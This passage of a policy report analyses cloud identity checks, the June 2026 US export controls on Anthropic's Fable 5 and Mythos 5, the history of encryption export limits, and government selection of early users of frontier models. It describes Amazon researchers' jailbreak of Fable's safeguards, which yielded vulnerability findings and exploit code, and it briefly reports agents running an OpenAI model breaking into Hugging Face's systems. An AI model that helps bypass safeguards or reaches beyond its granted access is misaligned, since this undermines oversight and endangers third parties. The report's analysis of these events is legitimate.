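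| January 2024 rule | All foreign customers of US cloud companies | Identity and ownership checks, reports on large training runs | Apparently never final |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled US technology | Whatever the bureau later decides | Passed the House, pending in the Senate at last report |
| Cloud Security Act | Suspected foreign adversaries | Nothing, but companies may report them | Introduced in June 2026 |
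| November 2026 rule | Companies based in China and other embargoed countries | A license for the chips that serve them | Issued as an interim final rule |

The last rule also gives American cloud companies an advantage over foreign rivals, regardless of how carefully each company checks its customers. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States if the seller reports the deal. A Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for a license while an American rival in the same city gets the same chips without one. The bureau cites the risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on to China, which is a real concern.

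### What the checks cost a small provider

Identity checks can favor the largest cloud providers even if the rules are the same for everyone. If the checks cost every provider $2 million a year, a provider with $20 million in revenue would spend 10% of its revenue on them, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.01%. The smaller provider might stop accepting foreign customers or sell itself to a larger company.

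The estimate in the January 2024 proposal is much lower than $2 million. The bureau put the total yearly cost at between $270,672 for 25 firms and $171.7 million for 1,837 firms, or about $11,000 to $93,000 per firm. The provider with $20 million in revenue would then spend at most about 0.5% of it, and the provider with $20 billion about 0.0005%. Although the smaller company would still spend a thousand times more of its revenue, 0.5% alone would drive few firms out of business.

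Part of the cost also grows with the number of customers. In the high estimate, each firm spends about $39,000 a year on checking new accounts, or roughly 1,000 accounts at 20 minutes each. A company the size of Amazon would have far more new accounts. About $40,000 more goes to updating the program three times a year, which is closer to a fixed cost. The draft would let a company that only resells another provider's service adopt that provider's program, which should save it some of the work.

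The bureau's figures may still be too low. They are based on the hours of managers and lawyers and don't include customers who leave for a foreign cloud to avoid the checks, though several commenters feared that special measures would have this effect. The figures also don't show how checks could affect the smallest customers. A 20-minute check costs about $39, more than a student renting a $10-a-month server pays in three months. A provider might reasonably decide not to serve such customers in countries where documents are hard to verify.

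Egan and Heim's threshold avoids most of this. A small provider without enough chips to train a frontier model would have no duties, and one that won a customer training such a model could afford the checks. Even at $2 million, the checks would cost 4% of a $50 million contract. A rule covering only the largest customers is therefore easier on small companies than a broad one, but it does nothing about criminals with small budgets.

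### What banks and a privacy law can teach

Identity checks can become expensive, as they have for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. By comparison, the 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN, the US agency that enforces the checks. Banks, and presumably their customers, bore most of the expense.

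The results are less impressive. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU ultimately confiscated only about 1.1% of criminal profits from 2010 to 2014. This figure understates what the checks achieve, because it leaves out crimes they deterred and cases police solved using bank records. But it gives little reason to think that collecting names stops most determined criminals.

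Enforcement greatly changed how banks behaved. The Bank Secrecy Act required American banks to report certain transactions, but regulators did not enforce this between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Evasion also increased, as some customers divided sums above the $10,000 daily reporting threshold among several days or accounts. An AI developer might similarly divide a training run among cloud companies.

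Banks also dropped customers who seemed risky. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that about 80% of banks along the southwestern border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were probably criminals, but others may just have run cash businesses near Mexico that weren't worth the paperwork. A cloud company could drop a small foreign developer for the same reason.

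The comparison with banks understates how well identity checks could work for large training runs. Banks have to watch hundreds of millions of accounts, but so few organizations buy enough computing to train a frontier model that a regulator could examine each one. For ordinary cloud customers, the checks may work less well than the comparison suggests. A bank sees the suspicious transfer itself, while a cloud company sees only that somebody is using a chip. An attacker can also run a small open-weight model without any cloud company, whereas people who launder large sums find it hard to avoid banks.

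The effect on competition is harder to predict. The best-known evidence on how a data rule changes a market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated, mostly because Google's and Facebook's shares grew.

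Identity checks at cloud companies would work differently. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, perhaps because they trusted large companies to follow the law or feared being liable for small ones. A cloud customer has less reason to worry about its provider's compliance, and some customers would prefer a provider that asks fewer questions, which could even move business away from the large American companies. The cloud market was also concentrated before any such rule, and the bureau describes it as dominated by four large providers.

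The increase in concentration after the privacy law had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely. The effect on the cloud market might last longer, because a small cloud company that closes because of a new rule can't reopen as easily as a website can restore a line of code.

The checks could also reduce competition by giving cloud companies information about their rivals. Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers and also develop models themselves. They already know how many chips each customer uses. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, they would also learn what a rival's next large project was for, and would exchange information with other providers about who was buying. Microsoft was among the first companies to call for KYC checks on AI. That doesn't make the idea wrong, but Egan and Heim warn that the government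 would need outside experts to avoid capture by the industry. They also want the government to settle, before providers start sharing information, how they can do so without reducing competition.

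## Can export controls decide who may use an AI model?

Rules on rented chips control the hardware behind a model, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Export controls can therefore stop people from using a model that an American company hosts, at least for a while, though it is much less clear whether US law allows this.

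### Items, destinations and licenses

An export control applies to an item, a destination or user, and often a purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technical information. An exporter finds the item's entry and checks whether the buyer's country requires a license. The exporter must also consider who the buyer is and how they will use the item, since even an unlisted product can need a license if it is going to a missile program. The State, Defense and Energy departments help Commerce review license applications.

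A company can also export knowledge without shipping anything. If an employer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an engineer from India who is on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a colleague with a green card could see the same designs without a license.

The bureau can impose a license requirement on a single company through a private letter, called an "is informed" letter, without making a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

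### The AI Diffusion Rule

The fullest attempt to sort countries into access tiers was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country but relaxed the requirement for some destinations. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, got the best terms. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely shut out. Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, were in a middle tier with national limits on computing power, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes. The usual limit through 2027 was equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

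The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. If open models are half a year behind, a closed model would no longer be controlled about half a year after reaching the frontier. That is sensible, because there is little point in guarding a model's weights when anyone can download a better model.

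Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, cloud providers were also supposed to ask about plans to export a model if a foreign customer used rented chips to train one above the threshold. But the rule dealt with who could own the chips or hold a copy of the model, so its control on weights did not reach ordinary users. Someone in Brazil who sends a prompt to a model in Virginia gets an answer, while the weights stay in Virginia.

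Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The bureau formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

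No new set of country tiers for models has taken its place. The November rule concerns chips and the data centers that house them. Its license requirement for serving Chinese-owned customers starts at computing power equal to roughly 760 H100s, and operators already above that level have 90 days to get a license. The control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. An "is informed" letter may be the government's easiest way to restrict a particular model quickly, and Commerce already used one in June.

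### June 9 to June 30, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. It says none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

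Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

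On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a license to export either model to any country or to release it to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

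Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A French student might log in from Chicago, or an American from Paris. Business customers had the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a deemed export could occur if a foreign employee used an internal tool that automatically passed requests to Fable. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

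Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable, so the public still could not use it.

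On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls he had imposed on both models 18 days earlier. Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Fable became available again on July 1, but the wider group of Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, still had no access to Mythos 5.

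### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

On June 12, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and said it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 30, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which makes the finding more serious than the first account suggested. But Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, and that Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities.

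A jailbreak can get past Fable's safeguards without unlocking anything dangerous, because Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks something within the margin, a more serious one unlocks a specific harmful task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic classifies Amazon's technique as minor.

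No common scale for judging jailbreaks existed in June. Anthropic has since proposed one and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily other people can find it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure, since weaker models gave the same help. It might score much higher on ease of use, because it seems to have required only a fairly simple request.

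Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose, and said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes another researcher, who had reviewed the findings directly and thought Amazon's team had asked only what normal defenders would ask.

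Some of these critics had an interest in the outcome. Signers of the open letter included security leaders at Nvidia, which is a Glasswing partner. The security industry also wants access to strong tools. But Stamos made a specific claim that the government could have rebutted by showing that Fable did something other public models could not. It does not appear to have published such evidence.

Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said CAISI, the government's testing center, makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily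 strong". CAISI could have believed this and still worried about one gap, but its view makes the worldwide order harder to justify.

Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern might explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a way around Fable's safeguards is little reason to restrict a model that already has fewer of them. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic's Canadian employees or a German bank had to lose access.

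Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills. On the order's scope, however, IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the ban on foreign nationals probably resulted from the only legal tool available, not from a wish to cut off Europe.

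A short pause would have been easier to defend, since officials could not be sure on June 12 what else the jailbreak might make possible. But restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit the danger. Even if Anthropic had been able to identify which users were American, American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak, and so could a foreign spy with a stolen American identity.

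Anthropic's fix, a new classifier, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. If the company's tests are right, the fix made the model less useful to ordinary programmers while blocking help that attackers could easily find elsewhere.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

The June order is lawful only if export law controls Claude models. The law covers "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not identify any such item, and says Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

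Export rules don't apply to software that is already widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could rely on this exception. That argument seems weak to the extent that Anthropic never gave out the software. It is also in tension with the company's better argument that users never receive the model.

That better argument depends on the meaning of "release". A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably qualify. A customer who sends a prompt gets back only an answer and never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It had also concluded, in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using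 software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June. The House had even passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote use.

Commerce would likely reply that access might gradually release the technology through distillation, in which a rival copies some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can barely read. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it.

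The analogy is good but not perfect. Anthropic itself says that Chinese companies have distilled its models on a large scale, so Commerce could argue that the risk is more than theoretical. Even then, the argument would support limiting accounts that collect huge numbers of answers, but not banning a foreign lawyer who asks Fable to check a contract.

Commerce could instead argue that some individual answers are controlled technology, a possibility Rozenshtein raises for outputs that might enable a cyberattack. This is probably the government's strongest theory, and it avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted whole models, and most of their answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify such a broad restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones,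 which is the same factual dispute as before.

The order must also fall within the powers that Lutnick cited. One is a rule that lets Commerce require a license when an item might go to military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce some factual basis for concern about those users. But Lutnick used the rule to restrict every foreign person in every country, which the firm calls unprecedented.

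The other power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process they believe the act requires. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and this kind of letter did not need one. That may be true of "is informed" letters in general, but it doesn't settle what the act requires for emerging technologies.

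### Other laws, and a lawsuit

Commerce had other options, though none fit well. The Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights was still in the regulations in June, but it covered nothing else, and the government had promised not to enforce it. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could place models with certain abilities in a temporary category for new technologies. That would at least give every developer the same published threshold.

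The Treasury Department can use sanctions to restrict some transactions that export rules don't cover, and its Russia sanctions already apply to certain cloud services. But the law behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. An older executive order on foreign threats to communications technology dealt mainly with imports, so it is even less suited to controlling who uses a model.

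A court might have settled some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23, it sued the government in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the export-control act. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were protected informational materials.

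Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before any known ruling. That left Legion with no ban to overturn, which gives a court good reason to dismiss the case as moot. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government could easily repeat what it did, and Commerce had reserved the right to do so. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, and the legal question remains open.

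That uncertainty probably helps the government more than the companies. An AI company that loses its best product for months while waiting for a ruling has a strong reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did. Even a legally doubtful order can influence other companies that want to avoid the next one. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June 2 executive order, which lets them voluntarily show the government new models before release.

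### What happened with encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to limit foreigners to a weaker version of a digital product. It treated strong encryption as a munition until the end of 1996 and continued to control exports for several more years. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. American companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore made a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for almost everyone else.

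In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message encrypted with the weaker, 40-bit export version of the Netscape browser, using idle time on ordinary research computers. The export limit was meant to help American intelligence agencies read foreign messages, but it also made those messages easier for criminals to read.

In 1997 the government made an exception that let foreign customers use 128-bit encryption when they connected to approved banks. Export browsers already contained the strong encryption but used it only if the bank's website presented a special certificate. Fable and Mythos have a similar design, since they are one model with different safeguards. A free Australian program called Fortify worked like a jailbreak for the browsers, unlocking strong encryption for other websites too.

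From 1997, the government also let companies export somewhat stronger 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover users' keys. The June 2026 settlement with Anthropic was much less intrusive, but it also gave the company market access in exchange for help with the government's security goals.

Foreign companies and volunteers soon offered substitutes. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University and their colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Australian programmers wrote SSLeay, a free encryption library that later became OpenSSL, now one of the main programs protecting the web. In January 2000, the United States dropped most of the limits and let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a one-time review.

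The weakened encryption remained a security risk long after the policy ended. Many servers and browsers still supported the old export keys to stay compatible with old software. In 2015, researchers found that an attacker who could intercept a connection could make both sides use a 512-bit RSA export key. Breaking such a key took hours and about $100 of rented computing. The attack, called FREAK, initially affected roughly a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted. Americans were vulnerable too, although the weak keys had been meant for foreigners.

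The lesson from this history that applies most directly to AI is that foreign substitutes can appear. Stamos made that argument in June, and two months later Z.ai released GLM‑5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Controls on American models can also drive customers away from American companies, as the encryption rules did. But substitutes take longer to appear in AI because a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips, which the United States also controls, whereas two programmers could write an encryption library from published mathematics.

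Control through an API is also much stronger than control over software that people keep on their own computers. Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide in an evening, whereas the US government could not have switched off a copy of Netscape in Paris. This advantage disappears if someone publishes the model's weights. Khawam (2026) also stresses this limit in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, but argues that controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints.

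The harm to security would also differ. A weak encryption option stayed on millions of machines for years, and attackers could force other people's computers to use it. An API provider can replace a bad safeguard everywhere at once, as Anthropic did with the classifier it trained after Amazon's report. Fable's weaker answers to foreigners would not weaken anyone's encryption. The main harm would be that foreign defenders failed to find some software flaws, including flaws in software that also runs in the United States.

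The encryption controls also led to a free-speech dispute that could return. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Such protections usually include clear standards, a deadline for the licensing decision and quick access to a court. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received Lutnick's letter.

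## What changes when a government helps choose the users?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited AI developers to show the government their strongest models early and to choose the first outside users together with it. This was a more cooperative arrangement than the export controls the Commerce Department imposed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later. The program is formally voluntary, but within seven weeks of the order the government had reportedly approved the customers for one OpenAI release, and CNBC was reporting that it would do the same for others.

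### The order of June 2

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, decides whether a model does well enough to be a "covered frontier model". The order sets no threshold, and the agencies share results with developers "as appropriate". The test covers only cyber skills, so being able to help someone design a biological virus would not qualify a model.

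A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model, and can work with the government to select those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then use the model before the public gets it, so the total delay could be much longer than 30 days.

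The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had tended to miss these defenders.

One clause bars using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline to take part without violating the order. Under another clause, which is standard in executive orders, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a company that the government leaves off a partner list would have to base any lawsuit on some other law.

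Industry helped shape these terms. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, but some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony that month, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

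### Thirteen days with GPT‑5.6 Sol

The first joint selection of users took place before there was a framework for it. On June 26, OpenAI announced its new flagship model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, but gave it only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one.

Accounts differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it sent a list. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says that around 20 organizations were approved and that OpenAI disclosed neither their names nor their types.

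OpenAI went along because it considered this the best path to a broad release within weeks. But the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

The government had some reason for caution. By OpenAI's account, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. It also found flaws in Chromium and Firefox, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had been about to offer roughly this level of skill, with safeguards, to anyone with an account.

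The Commerce Department's testing center evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The public got Sol on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. That is enough time to test safeguards further, but very little time to fix vulnerable software, because volunteers patch open-source software slowly. Without the partners' names, outsiders can't tell whether the head start went to vulnerable utilities or to OpenAI's best customers.

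### Gold Eagle and the disputed partner list

The order also called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws, which the administration launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already collecting reports of flaws and deciding which to fix first, so that defenders would not scan the same code twice. This is useful given the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws. The announcement does not mention approving anyone's access to a model.

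On July 17, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported a much larger role for the government. Citing two people familiar with the matter, it said that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these decisions.

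The White House denied this. An official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that Washington doesn't approve their AI releases. But the report was mainly about who gets early access, not whether a company may release a model. The report and the denial could both be true if officials approve the names on an early-access list but leave the release decision to the developer.

Later events support a weaker version of CNBC's report, as government selection seems to remain mainly at the highest level of access. The government now helps review applicants for the highest level of Anthropic's cyber program. But independent bug hunters can apply for Mythos at the lowest level, and the public can use Fable 5.2 and GPT‑6.2 Astra.

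It's also unclear how much Gold Eagle has to do with it. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the administration had not explained by the end of July how companies could join the clearinghouse or how it would protect the flaw reports they submitted. A list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any attacker who stole it.

### The framework that only some companies have seen

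The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Three days later, staff went through it with AI companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

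The public knows about the framework only through leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could include biology, which the order's test leaves out. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

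That last rule could matter a great deal to developers, who use unreleased models for their own research. It would also cover a period in which these models can be dangerous, as OpenAI found when agents running one broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The framework exempts open-weight models, so it would not cover a release like GLM‑5.3. Nolan describes two opposite worries about this exemption. Avoiding a review could help open-weight developers catch up, but customers might prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved".

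Firms that want to become trusted partners have had even less information. In August, Axios could not establish who would qualify, or whether any foreign government could. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the program and described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". In May, a company that wanted access from Anthropic knew whom to contact. By the fall, it might have had to persuade Anthropic, the national cyber director's office or the Treasury, without knowing which of them made the final decision.

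CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. The administration does not appear to have released it or a list of trusted partners since then.

### The testing center and the White House

For technical judgment, the government depends largely on a small Commerce Department center, known as CAISI until the administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The pause was not complete at first. A joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the center and its British counterpart came out in July.

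In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office (carried by PBS News as *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

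The center was never fully independent, because it belonged to the department whose secretary signed the June 12 letter. Moving it closer to the White House makes it easier for political staff to influence a test result, though there is no public evidence that they have done so. Ending publication probably does more damage, because other researchers can no longer compare the center's results with Britain's and notice if one model got unusually harsh treatment. A developer and an official can now describe the same unpublished test in opposite ways, as happened with Fable in the summer, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

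### Why companies say yes to a voluntary program

A developer can refuse a government request without violating the order, but it might still receive an export-control letter. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic receive one. When OpenAI announced its limited release on June 26, the public had been without Fable for two weeks, and nobody outside the government knew when the ban would end.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day (an invented figure). A 13-day limited release would then cost it at most $130 million. If refusing could lead to an 18-day ban like Anthropic's, which would cost $180 million, the developer should accept the limited release only if it considers a ban more than 72% likely. If it fears a 180-day ban, which would cost $1.8 billion, a likelihood of just over 7% is enough reason to accept. The less a company knows about how long a ban would last, the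 less likely a ban has to be for the company to accept, and officials may not even have to mention one.

Government contracts give officials another source of pressure. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a legal analysis of the order, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note that the order has no penalties for developers who stay out, but warn that those developers may be at a disadvantage in winning contracts or in being chosen as trusted partners themselves. Anthropic had already lost government business. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk, which barred it from working with the department and its contractors, and left it out of a set of agreements with other AI companies in the spring, according to DW.

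The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the program is voluntary in name only. The think tank has long opposed Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the program a de facto licensing regime. PYMNTS reported that an adviser who works with the large labs told Politico the labs seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

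None of this proves that OpenAI acted out of fear. It was also helping the administration write the framework, and might have accepted a two-week delay to get better rules later. But it publicly objected to the process before following it, which suggests it thought refusing would be worse. "De facto licensing" describes June and July fairly well. It fits the end of the year less well, because by then companies were releasing strong models to the public every few weeks, and it was unclear how many had gone through the framework.

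### Two kinds of gatekeeper

| | AI company | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knows the model and sees what users ask it | Has secret intelligence on hackers and hostile states |
| Accountability | To its board, investors and customers | To Congress and voters, if they learn of the decision |
| Conflict of interest | Sells access, and sometimes competes with applicants | Uses the models itself and buys from their developers |
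| Legal review | Limited, since a company can usually choose its customers | Possible for formal orders, difficult for informal requests |
| Political pressure | Can lose contracts or export permission | Comes from the president and other senior officials |

The government's conflicts of interest are less obvious than a company's. The NSA hacks foreign computers and helps defend American ones, and under the order its director decides which models the government may see early. A month of exclusive access to a model that finds unknown flaws could help with either job. The order provides for restrictions on how the government uses the models but leaves the terms to the framework, which the public can't read.

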